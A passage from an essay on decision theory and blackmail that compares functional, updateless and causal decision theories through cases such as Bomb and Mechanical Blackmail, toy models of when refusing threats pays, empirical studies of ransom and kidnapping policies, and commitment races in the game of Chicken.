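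An intention to refuse blackmail has the same problem. It helps you only if someone detects it in advance, and carrying it out only hurts you. If you think paying is the rational response to a live threat, and you expect to act rationally, it is unclear how you can intend to refuse. Parfit's islander has to change his beliefs, and Schwarz's Donald has to change his desires. Soares claims he doesn't need to change either. In the exchange MIRI published, he says of the transparent boxes, "I can just decide to one-box and let the matter rest there." He says evolution gave people a capacity to do what they promised, which also helps him keep New Year's resolutions.

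### Bomb

The best-known counterexample to FDT, from Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), involves no blackmailer. You must choose between two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated your choice and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life ahead of you, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

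MacAskill says that under FDT you should take Left. If your procedure returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and Left would almost certainly be empty. Judged by the prior probabilities, taking Right almost always costs you $100, while taking Left almost always costs nothing but carries one chance in a trillion trillion of burning to death. So Left is the better policy unless you would pay more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to avoid that death, and people accept a far greater risk of death when they cross a road to collect $100.

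MacAskill objects that you no longer face a tiny risk, because you know what is in the box. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires you to choose the act with the highest payoff if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring you. CDT and EDT satisfy it here by recommending Right, while FDT violates it.

The story doesn't say what the simulated you saw. A commenter on MacAskill's post points out that if it saw an empty Left box, your response to a visible bomb didn't affect the prediction. An updateless agent who sees a bomb can then take Right. The case is a problem for FDT only if the predictor simulated you looking at the bomb.

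The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, gives a similar case without that gap. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time puts everyone to sleep and wakes you only if he predicts that you will cut off your own leg thirty years later, for no further benefit. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if you wake up and thirty years pass, it would be crazy to cut off your leg, since you are already awake.

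This case has the same structure as Parfit's driver. In both, a predictor has already given you something valuable because they expected you to make a sacrifice that no longer gains you anything. Yet many people who would keep their leg would pay the driver. Losing a leg is a much larger sacrifice, and you made a promise only to the driver, so people may be responding to those differences rather than to the structure that the two decision theories disagree about. People may also be responding to the details of Bomb, because burning to death is so horrible that one chance in a trillion trillion is hard to take seriously. Schwarz's $1 example has more ordinary stakes, but it too pairs a trivial payment with a disaster.

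### The unlucky refuser

Demski replied to MacAskill in the comments. He judges a policy by its expected value under the prior that defines the problem, and by that standard Left is best. Someone who takes Left and finds the bomb is like a gambler who made a good bet, at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, and lost.

MacAskill had anticipated this standard and thought it gave absurd results. In his example, you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have tasted both and now know you prefer hummus. The prior favours avocado, but surely you should order hummus. Demski answers that the best policy, judged from the prior, is "order whichever I turn out to like", which tells you to order hummus. An updateless agent uses new information like anyone else, except where other people's earlier actions depended on how it would respond.

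This answers the sandwich case but not Bomb. Demski's gambler has already lost and can't take back his bet, whereas you can still take Right. A closer comparison is a gambler who may withdraw his stake after seeing the dice. He would withdraw it every time he lost. Demski could say that no casino would offer such good odds to someone it expected to do that, just as the predictor leaves Left empty only for people she expects to take it. That is a good reason to want to be a gambler who never withdraws, but it doesn't explain why this gambler, who has seen that he lost and can still withdraw his stake, should leave it on the table.

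*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* makes a similar comparison, to a bet on a fair coin that pays you $100 on heads and costs you $10 on tails. If the coin was going to land tails but you didn't know that, it would be unfair to criticize you for betting. This is true, but the person facing Bomb has read the note and so knows where the bomb is before choosing.

Someone could also try to show that functional agents lose in other problems too. In a problem called Newcomb's Revenge, a predictor gives you $1,000,000 if you would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so only causal agents get the money. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a forum reply to Bentham's Bulldog, answers that you can invent a mirror-image problem to favour either theory. It proposes comparing theories only on fair problems, in which predictors respond to what you would do, not to which theory you follow,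 and nobody deceives you or your simulation about which problem you are in. Commenters dispute whether Newcomb's problem is fair, since its predictor penalizes people who choose the causally useful act. But even if both sides agreed on which problems are fair, they could still disagree about Schwarz's victim, because one side would count all the occasions on which she might have faced a blackmailer and the other would count only this one.

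If the predictor is accurate enough, agents who refuse rarely face threats, which supports a policy of refusing. (Schwarz accepts that a functional agent would pay $1 to a sufficiently unreliable blackmailer.) But once you stipulate that the threat is real and the predictor has erred, refusing gains you nothing in that situation.

### Are you the prediction?

A second reply is that you can't be sure the threat is real, because you might be the blackmailer's simulation of you reading her letter. The same doubt came up with the termite letter, but it matters more here because, if you are the simulation, refusing stops her from blackmailing the real you.

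How much this helps depends on how you reason. Suppose the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail always runs one perfect simulation of you, and writes to the real you if and only if the simulation pays. Suppose also that you care only about the real person's money, and think you are equally likely to be anyone reading the letter.

| | If you expect to pay | If you expect to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be reading the letter | The simulation or the real you, with equal probability | Only the simulation |
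| Average loss if you pay | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss if you refuse | $500,000 | $0 |
| What a causal agent does | Pays | Refuses |

The million dollars in the top right is there because, if the simulation paid, the blackmailer would run the program against a real person who then refused. A causal agent therefore does whatever she already expected to do. An evidential agent refuses, because if she refuses, she must be the simulation and the real person loses nothing, whereas if she pays, the real person loses $1,000. So uncertainty about being simulated can make agents refuse without FDT, though a causal agent who starts out expecting to pay will still pay.

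None of this applies if you know that you are the real victim. Bentham's Bulldog stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious, so anyone who is conscious knows they aren't the simulation. A defender could answer that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person would be conscious too, but a predictor might not need such a detailed model. You can often predict what your friends will do without creating copies of them.

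Selfish preferences raise a further problem for UDT. A commenter on MacAskill's post imagines someone who cares only about what happens to *this* person, the one now looking at the bomb. If she is a simulation, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will kill her. So she takes Right. UDT can't express her preferences, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The commenter considers this a problem for a theory of how people should choose, but not for the design of AI systems, which needn't have selfish values.

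Another version of the reply involves no simulation. A commenter quoted on Schwarz's page says that the story never establishes whether "you" are the real victim or a hypothetical one the blackmailer is considering. On this view, your decision settles which you are, and if you refuse, you are probably hypothetical. Schwarz says that he is sure he is real and that nothing he can do would make him hypothetical. He is right if the story stipulates that the letter is real, and then the only point left in the reply is that refusers seldom receive one.

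### Ruling out the threat

Soares's own defence builds on his earlier point that any agent choosing between acts has to imagine some impossible futures. He says the purpose of a decision procedure is to make the bad futures the impossible ones.

Soares illustrates this with the cosmic-ray case, in which an evidential agent settles for $1 because she believes that she will take the $100 only if a ray has struck her. A causal agent with the same belief takes the $100 anyway, which shows that the belief was false. Nobody can put her in the situation as described, and Soares counts this as a success for CDT. He wants agents to respond to blackmailers in the same way. If you refuse to pay, it is false that an infallible blackmailer who writes only to people who will pay has written to you, so no refuser can ever be in that situation.

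This argument works against an infallible blackmailer. No refuser ever suffers the loss that supposedly follows from refusing after a letter arrives, so nothing offsets the benefits of refusing. A commenter used the argument against Schwarz, saying that his victims of FDT were logically impossible. Schwarz replied that his predictors are all fallible. A refuser could then receive a real letter, though this is improbable, and refusing wouldn't undo it. Soares says that a decision theory should make bad futures impossible "or at least very unlikely". With a fallible predictor, refusing can only make them very unlikely, so the argument becomes the earlier one about rarity.

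*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) answers MacAskill by appealing to subjunctive dependence, the relation between the two calculators. But if the predictor forecasts Right and you take Left, your computation and hers gave different results. Subjunctive dependence explains why this almost never happens, but it doesn't help you when it does.

A note in the MIRI exchange credits Levinstein with a comparison to game theory. Game theorists often ask what players would do at a point that rational players would never reach, because the answer affects what everyone does earlier. A blackmailer does the same when she asks how a refuser would respond to a letter. Standard theory usually also requires a player's choice at such a point to be the best one available from there on. In his comments on MacAskill's post, Demski describes UDT as what you get if you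 drop this requirement and look only for the best strategy for the game as a whole. The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail exploits the requirement by writing to you, since anyone who follows it will pay once the letter arrives.

### Acts and commitments

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are answering different questions, and he compares decision theory to chess. Checkmate defines winning, but to win you follow rules of thumb such as not bringing your queen out too early. Likewise, CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, whereas most of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments concern which procedure an agent would do best to follow. He suggests applying CDT to everything, including acts, rules and characters. On this view, it is right to be someone who refuses blackmail, if that keeps blackmailers away, but still wrong to refuse once the threat has been made. He dislikes the label "rational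 irrationality" because the disposition is rational and the act is irrational, so no single thing is both.

One of Schwarz's technical complaints supports this reading. Donald can refuse only if somebody has blackmailed him, so asking what would happen if he refused means imagining a situation in which he has been blackmailed. The functional agent's loss of $0 comes from a situation in which nobody blackmails her, so it can't be the result of refusing. Schwarz advises defenders of FDT to say openly that they are evaluating what the theory recommends, not what the agent does.

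A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* makes nearly the same distinction, saying that CDT identifies the most rational act in one situation, while FDT and UDT identify the most useful algorithm across all situations, and that the best algorithm sometimes performs an irrational act. Some contributors to forum discussions in 2026 would treat commitment as a separate subject. They suggest committing now to whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to do, and thinking of keeping that commitment as loyalty to your past self. You would then behave much like an FDT agent without having to call it rational to burn to death.

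This reading removes much of the dispute. Both sides can agree that you should become a refuser if you expect blackmailers who can tell who would refuse, and that a refuser who faces a real threat would lose less by paying. But you may not be able to act on both judgements at once. Kavka's puzzle suggests that you can't sincerely intend to do something you expect to think irrational when the time comes. The same commenter says that people can't really precommit. If you resolve today to wash the dishes tomorrow, you will still have to decide tomorrow, and your resolution will only be advice from an earlier self.

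*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* replies with an imagined argument between you and tomorrow's self about the transparent boxes. Tomorrow's self wants the extra $1,000 and points out that you won't be the one choosing. The post questions why the later self should automatically win, since you are the same person on both days and the earlier self's view makes you richer.

The post also describes what can happen to someone who always acts on her later self's preferences, using a case adapted from the philosopher Jack Spencer. Box 3 holds $40. A predictor has put $100 in whichever of Boxes 1 and 2 he expects her not to take, or $50 in each if he expects her to take Box 3. Boxes 1 and 2 always hold $100 between them, so a causal agent expects $50 or more from at least one of them and never takes Box 3. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, she averages $5. If she is first offered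 a choice between $10 and a turn at the boxes, with the predictor making his forecast only if she plays, she foresees how she would choose and takes the $10, although she could have played and taken the $40.

She hasn't violated MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs principle, since she never knows what is in Boxes 1 and 2. But she has given up a guaranteed $40 because she can't rely on herself to take it. A causal theorist could advise her to resolve to take Box 3 and stick to it. But according to the post, the same resolve would justify leaving the $1,000 in the transparent boxes, which the principle forbids. It would also justify refusing a blackmailer who has already made the threat.

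Demski doesn't want to separate the questions. He thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should pick the best acts. He points out that causal and evidential agents who could choose a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT over their own theories, while a functional agent would keep hers. MacAskill replies that the best procedure depends on the world you live in, and that if people burned functional agents at the stake, you would want any other theory.

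The two readings differ on what someone should do if she never thought about blackmail until the letter came. If the reason to refuse is to keep a commitment, she should pay, because she hasn't made one. Under FDT, she should still refuse, because the blackmailer was predicting her decision procedure whether or not she had ever resolved to refuse. Soares says in the MIRI exchange that he has committed himself even for problems that began in his past, but he concedes that no argument could persuade a true causal agent to do the same.

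## When refusing is the better policy, and the evidence from ransom

An agent that chooses its policy from the prior doesn't refuse every threat. It refuses in Mechanical Blackmail, where paying $1,000 stops a program that would cost you $1,000,000, because the blackmailer never mistakes a refuser for a payer. Real blackmailers make mistakes, and some threaten people without caring whether they will pay, so the agent has to weigh the risk of suffering the harm against the payments it avoids. Toy models in which everyone cares only about average gains and losses give thresholds for when refusing is better. These thresholds aren't measurements, but they show what to look for in the evidence on real ransoms.

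### How accurate the blackmailer must be

Let *L* be the threatened harm, *d* the amount demanded, and *q* the probability that the blackmailer forecasts your response correctly, whatever your policy is. She threatens you if and only if she expects you to pay. A payer therefore receives a threat with probability *q* and then loses *d*. A refuser receives one only if the forecast is wrong, which has probability 1 − *q*, and then loses *L*.

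Paying: q × d

Refusing: (1 − q) × L

Refusing is better if (1 − *q*) × *L* is less than *q* × *d*, that is, if *q* is above *L* / (*L* + *d*).

| | Mechanical Blackmail | Counterfactual Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and demand | $1,000,000 and $1,000 | $150 million and $100 million |
| Accuracy above which refusing is better | 99.9% | 60% |
| Average cost of paying, at 99% accuracy | $990 | $99 million |
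| Average cost of refusing, at 99% accuracy | $10,000 | $1.5 million |

A functional agent would pay a blackmailer who offered the terms in the middle column and was right 99% of the time, like the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that their agents "resist extortion in blackmail dilemmas" is true for their infallible blackmailer but not for this one. The same calculation applies to Schwarz's victim, who can avoid ruin by paying $1. If ruin means losing $1,000,000, a functional agent refuses only if the blackmailer is wrong in fewer than about one in a million forecasts.

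None of this matters for the termite letter, because a refuser who gets it by mistake loses nothing.

A blackmailer who understands these thresholds will ask for less. At 99% accuracy and with $1,000,000 at stake, an agent that compares policies pays any demand below about $10,100, because refusing would be the worse policy, and refuses anything higher. The blackmailer can therefore still collect about 1% of the harm by keeping the demand small.

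A single accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish between the blackmailer's two possible mistakes. If she mistakes a payer for a refuser, she only loses income. Refusers suffer only when she mistakes one of them for a payer. Suppose she writes to half of all payers and to one refuser in 10,000. With the sums from Mechanical Blackmail, payers lose $500 on average and refusers lose $100, so refusing is better even though she misses half the payers. The researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail is also careful to avoid targeting refusers, because releasing the virus against one would cost her $150 million.

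But her caution protects refusers only if there are enough of them. If she doesn't mind risk, she breaks even by threatening everyone when 60% of her targets pay. If 90% pay, threatening everyone earns her 0.9 × $100 million − 0.1 × $150 million, or $75 million per target, so she doesn't need to forecast anything. A lone refuser then receives as many threats as anyone else and would do better to pay, although all the targets would be safe if enough of them refused.

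### People who would threaten you anyway

Some threateners, like Parfit's forgetful islander or the arsonist who enjoys fires, don't respond to your policy. Suppose a share *s* of the people who would threaten a payer are unconditional in this way, and the rest can tell perfectly who will pay and threaten only those people. For each potential threatener, a payer loses d. A refuser loses L to each unconditional threatener and nothing to the others, an average of s × L. Refusing is therefore better only if *s* is below d / L.

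With $1,000,000 at stake and a demand of $1,000, that limit is 0.1%, so two such people in a thousand are enough to make paying the better policy. With $150 million at stake and a demand of $100 million, the limit is two-thirds. Mistakes by the other threateners lower the limit, in this case to 60% if they misjudge you 10% of the time.

If you could tell the two kinds of threatener apart, you would pay the unconditional ones and refuse the others. But that policy would give every threatener a reason to look unconditional, and some might deliberately become unconditional.

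### Refusing some of the time

Tossing a coin to decide whether to pay only wasted money in the termite case, but it can help against real threats, because a fairly small chance of refusal may deter the threatener.

Suppose you pay with probability *x*, and the threatener knows *x* but can't predict whether you will pay on a given occasion. If you pay, she gains *d*. If you refuse, she carries out the threat and loses *c*. Her average gain from threatening you is *x* × *d* − (1 − *x*) × *c*. She leaves you alone if this is negative, which happens when *x* is less than *c* / (*c* + *d*).

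In Mechanical Blackmail the program ruins the blackmailer too, so c is $1,000,000. You could pay 99.8% of the time and she would still stay away, since she would expect $998 in payments and $2,000 in damage. If someone threatened you regardless, you would lose $2,998 on average instead of $1,000,000, so the share of unconditional threateners you can tolerate rises from 0.1% to about a third. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the system could pay almost 60% of the time.

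Refusing deters an attacker only if carrying out the threat is expensive. Ransomware locks a victim's files until someone pays for the key, and leaving them locked costs the attacker practically nothing. If that cost, c, is $1 and the demand is $1,000, you deter the attacker only by paying less than 0.1% of the time. When c is near zero, almost any chance of payment makes the threat worthwhile. The attacker also has little reason to find out who refuses, so even someone who never pays may get no protection.

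Deterrence then depends on the cost of making the threat, k, which includes the punishment the threatener expects. She stays away if x × d is below k + (1 − x) × c. If c is zero, k is $50 and the demand is $1,000, you can pay less than 5% of the time without attracting her. Better policing raises k, so it can deter threats even when victims often pay.

### Building a reputation

Most extortionists can't accurately predict a stranger's choices, but they can find out what he did last time. This gives an agent who follows causal decision theory a reason to refuse even without a predictor, because refusing now causes later extortionists to expect another refusal.

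The standard model is the chain-store game, which the game theorist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain has shops in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one opens, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts both of them. Selten had written a game model of kidnapping two years earlier, and the chain-store game is easy to recast as extortion, with the chain as the victim. Suppose 20 people get a chance to threaten you one after another, each having seen how you treated the earlier ones, and the sums at stake are those in Counterfactual Blackmail.

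By the time the twentieth threatens you, there is nobody left to deter, so you pay. He can predict this, so he threatens you whatever you did before. Refusing the nineteenth therefore wouldn't deter the twentieth, and you pay the nineteenth as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier threat, so you pay all 20 and lose $2 billion. Selten called this result a paradox. He accepted the logic, but admitted that in the chain store's position he would fight the early rivals anyway.

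David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a little doubt about whether the victim would ever pay removes most of the paradox. Suppose threateners think there is a 1% chance that you always refuse. Each threatener gains $100 million if you pay and loses $150 million if you don't, so he stays away if he thinks a refusal is at least 40% likely.

The last threatener needs that 40% to come entirely from the chance that you are a committed refuser. For the one before him, a 16% chance is enough. An ordinary victim will sometimes refuse him as a bluff, just often enough to bring the overall chance of refusal to 40%. After such a refusal, 16 parts in 40 belong to the committed type, which is exactly the 40% that deters the last threatener. Each earlier threatener needs only 0.4 times as much doubt as the one after him:

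| Threats still to come, including this one | Chance of a committed refuser that deters him |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.02% |
| 6 | 0.41% |

With a 1% chance, the first 15 threateners all stay away, and only the last five are worth worrying about.

An ordinary victim is willing to bluff because one refusal costs an extra $50 million and each later threat it prevents saves $100 million. The sums are much less favourable in Mechanical Blackmail, where refusing costs an extra $999,000 and each prevented threat saves $1,000. A refusal there would have to prevent 999 later threats to break even.

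A government whose citizens travel in dangerous places faces a long series of threats, like the chain store. The family of a single hostage usually faces only one, and if it refuses to pay, other families get most of the benefit. We can use evidence about ransom policies to estimate how much kidnappers respond to refusal, but not to test whether FDT is right, since causal agents also build reputations by refusing.

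### Do kidnappers avoid countries that refuse?

The United States has refused to make concessions to terrorists since March 1973, when the group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum. The kidnappers' demands included the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told a press conference that the government would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the kidnappers murdered two Americans and a Belgian. Jenkins (2018) reports in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that officials turned Nixon's answer into a general policy without comparing alternatives. They came to defend it mainly as a deterrent. In 2012 a senior American official, David Cohen, said that kidnappers now preferred not to take Americans or Britons.

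Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested that claim. They compared the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which somebody made a concession:

| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
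| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union, without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Their statistical model treats the number of kidnappings each month as a random count around an underlying rate, which can jump at dates estimated from the data. They found that kidnappers' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978.

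These effects are large, but most kidnappings would happen even without concessions. If conceding raises the number by 64% to 87%, a country that refuses still suffers between 53 and 61 kidnappings for every 100 it would have suffered by conceding. In the simple model, this means more than half of the threateners are unconditional. Refusing is then better only if conceding does at least 53% to 61% as much harm per kidnapping as refusing does.

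Concessions may not have caused the whole increase. Eight of the ten paying countries are in the European Union, so two of the three groups largely overlap. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans. A rise in kidnappings there would look like a response to European ransoms even if the kidnappers took whoever was nearest.

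Two other studies found no sign that kidnappers choose by nationality. Jenkins reports that Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, at West Point, looked at jihadist kidnappings from 2001 to 2015 and found no discernible increase in kidnappings of French citizens, despite France's reputation for paying. They concluded that kidnappers mostly take people who happen to be within reach. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a think tank report on 1,185 Western hostages, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. It counted 225 American, 148 Italian, 143 French and 137 British hostages since 2001.

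Americans head that list, but this doesn't show that refusing is useless. More Americans may have been within reach of kidnappers, and none of these counts adjusts for the number of citizens exposed. Brandt and colleagues ask instead how many more Americans kidnappers would have taken if the United States had paid, so both findings could be true. The basic data are also poor. The University of Maryland's terrorism database, which Jenkins uses, lists 94 kidnappings of Americans from 2000 to 2016, fewer than half of New America's total. New America also includes people taken by pirates, which may explain part of the gap.

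Arin, Feess, Kuhlenkasper and colleagues (2019), in *Negotiating with Terrorists*, studied 1,435 hostage events in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005, using a model that allows the effect of concessions to change direction as they become more common. Moderate rates of successful negotiation were followed by more terrorist attacks, as the case for refusing would suggest. Higher rates tended to have the opposite effect. The study measured terrorism in general, not kidnapping, so it doesn't directly contradict Brandt and colleagues, but it is evidence against assuming that every extra concession makes matters worse.

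### Why refusal may not reach the kidnapper

Jenkins argues that a kidnapper might ignore a policy of refusal because he doesn't know about it, doesn't believe it, or doesn't care. Of 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, 18 were carried out by remote tribal groups or lone individuals, who probably didn't know the American policy. Another 118 were carried out by unknown perpetrators, who appear to have been mostly criminal gangs after cash. Such gangs don't care whether the money comes from a government or a family, and the American policy has never stopped families and companies from paying.

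Kidnappers also had reason to doubt that the United States would refuse to make concessions. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon. The kidnappers released some hostages but took others, so the number they held stayed about the same.

Even after 2001, someone made a concession in about one in ten cases involving Americans. For a kidnapper who demands $1 million and loses nothing by killing or releasing the hostage if no one pays, a one-in-ten chance of the full amount is worth about $100,000. He will stay away only if the expense and the risk of prison together outweigh that. Many kidnappers also want publicity, or want to show that they can humiliate a powerful government, and they achieve this whether or not anyone pays.

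RAND's case studies of Latin America in the 1970s show how hard it is to isolate the effect of refusing. Brazil released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one, which seems to show concessions inviting larger demands. Uruguay refused, but its urban guerrillas, the Tupamaros, kept kidnapping people, often for publicity. In Argentina the government refused but companies paid, so the guerrillas switched from kidnapping officials to kidnapping executives, and demands grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in all three countries.

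Jenkins attributes the decline mainly to the destruction of the kidnapping groups, often by brutal means. Similarly, he says ordinary kidnappings remain uncommon in the United States because the police usually catch the kidnappers, even though families routinely pay. In the model, a high *k* offsets a high *x* in this case. He thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it, though he calls this "soft ground".

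### What refusing costs the hostages

The studies agree much more closely about what happens to hostages after capture. In Loertscher and Milton's data, jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages, 32% of their British hostages and 12% of their Western hostages who weren't American. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* reports that eight in ten European Union hostages held by these groups were freed, compared with one in four Americans and one in three Britons.

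A rough calculation combines these figures with the estimates of deterrence. Suppose a country that pays has 100 citizens kidnapped, and 12 of them die. If refusing cuts kidnappings to between 53 and 61, and the kidnappers then kill 47% of the hostages, 25 to 29 people die. At the British death rate, 17 to 20 die. Refusing would save lives only if the death rate stayed below about 20% to 22%.

The calculation probably overstates the harm of refusing, since it attributes the whole difference in death rates to the policy. Jihadist groups had other reasons to kill Americans and Britons, whose countries led the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. But Loertscher and Milton note that France has a similar reputation among these groups, and French hostages go free far more often. New America also found that more French hostages died after France moved towards refusing concessions in 2010.

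A government deciding whether to pay has to count more than hostage deaths, because ransoms can also fund attacks on people who never appear in the kidnapping figures. In Argentina a single kidnapping could bring in $1 million or more, a sum that took the Tupamaros about 30 bank robberies. Ransom income varies a good deal between groups. New America estimates that ransoms provided no more than 4% of the Islamic State's income in 2014.

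### Freezing the family's money

An Italian law of March 1991 tried to take the decision whether to pay a ransom away from victims' families by requiring the authorities to freeze the assets of the hostage and the immediate family. A family that can't easily get at its money doesn't need the strength of will to refuse. If kidnappers respond to what they expect to collect, such a law ought to reduce kidnapping.

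Kidnapping for ransom almost disappeared from Italy, but most of the decline came before a 1991 law made freezing assets compulsory. In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of the Calabrian mafia, Barbieri and Mete (2021) count 511 kidnappings across Italy between 1974 and 1984, or 46 a year, and 102 between 1985 and 1994, or about ten a year. The compulsory freeze can't explain a decline that began six years earlier, though magistrates could already freeze assets at their own discretion, which may have contributed.

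Barbieri and Mete think several things together ended the kidnappings. The mafia was making more money from cocaine, with less risk. Television had turned the victims' families into national figures, and politicians who feared for their seats wanted the kidnappings to stop.

The case they examine most closely also shows that paying doesn't always end a threat. Kidnappers seized Cesare Casella in Pavia in January 1988. His family paid one billion lire that August, and the kidnappers told them to treat it as a first instalment. Later demands reached five billion lire. He was still a captive in January 1990, when he freed himself from the stake he was tied to and walked to a nearby house. The simple models assume that paying d removes the harm. If the kidnapper may demand more money later, the expected cost of paying is higher than the first demand, which makes refusing a better option than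 those models suggest.

In *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012) studied how the freeze affected kidnappings that still took place. They collected 134 cases from Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 in which the hostage survived. In their basic comparison, the law had no significant effect on how long hostages were held. But kidnappings had been getting longer for decades, and once they allowed for this trend, a captivity was about three times as likely to end on any given day after the law as before it.

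The average combines very short and very long kidnappings. After 1991 some ended within four days, before the authorities could freeze anything, while others lasted about 200 days as families tried to raise money in secret. Only about 17 of the 134 cases fall under the compulsory freeze, so a few unusual kidnappings could change the result. Very short ones may also have gone unreported, particularly if families wanted to keep control of their money, which would make the law look more effective at preventing kidnappings than it was.

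Researchers still disagree about how much such laws deter. Jenkins found that outlawing ransoms led to no discernible decline in kidnappings in the countries that tried it. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon, in *Ransom Kidnapping*, say that limiting a family's ability to pay reduces kidnappings but may lead to more deaths and longer captivity.

Harsher punishment can have a similar side effect. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) found that more Italian kidnappings ended in death after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping. A kidnapper who already faced a long sentence had less to lose by killing the hostage. Death rates fell when Italy later raised the penalty for murder.

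## Opponents who commit first, and the limits of updatelessness

In the ransom models, the threatener's habits were fixed. She either predicted you with a certain accuracy or was one of the people who threaten everyone. But a threatener who knows that you decide by policy can choose her habits accordingly. She may commit before you do, or pretend to be someone no policy could deter. Whether an updateless agent can still resist her depends heavily on its prior beliefs about such people.

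### What the prior guarantees

By definition, an updateless agent is guaranteed only that no other policy has a higher expected utility than its own, calculated from its prior. The agent therefore never expects to gain by binding itself in advance, because it already does what it would have bound itself to do.

The agent also has no reason to avoid information, since its policy can specify how to use whatever it learns, as in Demski's answer about the sandwiches. Yudkowsky makes the same point but allows one exception, when somebody punishes the agent merely for knowing something.

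The guarantee holds on average over all the worlds the agent considered possible. The agent may have given the actual world little weight, and a policy that does well on average can do terribly against a particular opponent. The calculation also assumes that the agent has thought of every relevant possibility and can work out how each opponent would respond to each policy.

### A game of Chicken

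*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) explores these limits with the game of Chicken. Two drivers, Alice and Bob, head straight for each other, and each can swerve or dare (drive on). Alice loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves while Bob dares, and nothing if she dares while he swerves. To complete the game, we assume that Bob has the same payoffs and that each loses 0.5 if both swerve.

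| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | Each loses 0.5 | Alice loses 1, Bob loses nothing |
| Alice dares | Alice loses nothing, Bob loses 1 | Each loses 10 |

In the game of Chicken, each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If Bob visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so Alice does best to swerve. In extortion, a threatener who commits to carrying out the threat is like a driver who goes straight, and so is a victim who refuses to pay.

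Suppose Bob moves first but can predict Alice perfectly. If she updates on his move before choosing, she will swerve whenever he dares, so he dares and she loses 1. If she is updateless, she can adopt the policy of daring even if he dares. Bob foresees that daring would cause a crash, so he swerves and she loses nothing.

Her policy works only because Bob responds to it. Macé and colleagues add a "crazy" driver, who dares regardless of her policy. Let *p* be Alice's prior probability that she is facing one. If her policy is to dare, she loses 10 × *p* on average. If her policy is to swerve whenever the other driver dares, both kinds of driver dare and she always loses 1. Daring is better if *p* is below 10%. The ransom models have a similar limit on unconditional threateners.

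| Alice's prior for a crazy driver | Her best policy if he dares | Average loss, by her prior | Loss to a normal driver | Loss to a crazy driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Dare | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 20% | Swerve | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Alice's guarantee holds in both rows. But if her prior is 5% and half the drivers she meets are crazy, she loses 5 on average, when she could have lost 1 by swerving. If her prior is 20% and no driver is crazy, they all take advantage of her.

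### Committing without looking

A threatener might try to beat a refuser by committing to ignore her policy. In Parfit's island story, the man with the bomb foolishly failed to threaten in advance that he would ignore any change in the islander's disposition. If he had made that threat and meant it, becoming someone who ignores threats would not have freed the islander.

Suppose Alice can see that Bob has no steering wheel. If her policy is to swerve for drivers without wheels and dare against everyone else, any driver who can predict her will throw out his wheel, so she loses 1 to everybody. Let *b* be the share of drivers who would throw out the wheel whatever her policy was. If she always dares, only they will crash into her, so she loses 10 × *b* on average. Daring is still better when *b* is below 10%, so being able to see the missing wheel hasn't changed her best policy.

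A driver who throws out his wheel without first working out what Alice would do counts towards *b*, however clever he is otherwise. He might throw it out because he expects most people to swerve. In an essay that Macé and colleagues quote, Daniel Kokotajlo calls the resulting dynamic the commitment races problem. Agents who simply respond to others' commitments give in to anyone who commits before them and bully anyone who commits later. Each therefore wants to commit as early as possible, even though all of them would do better to learn more first.

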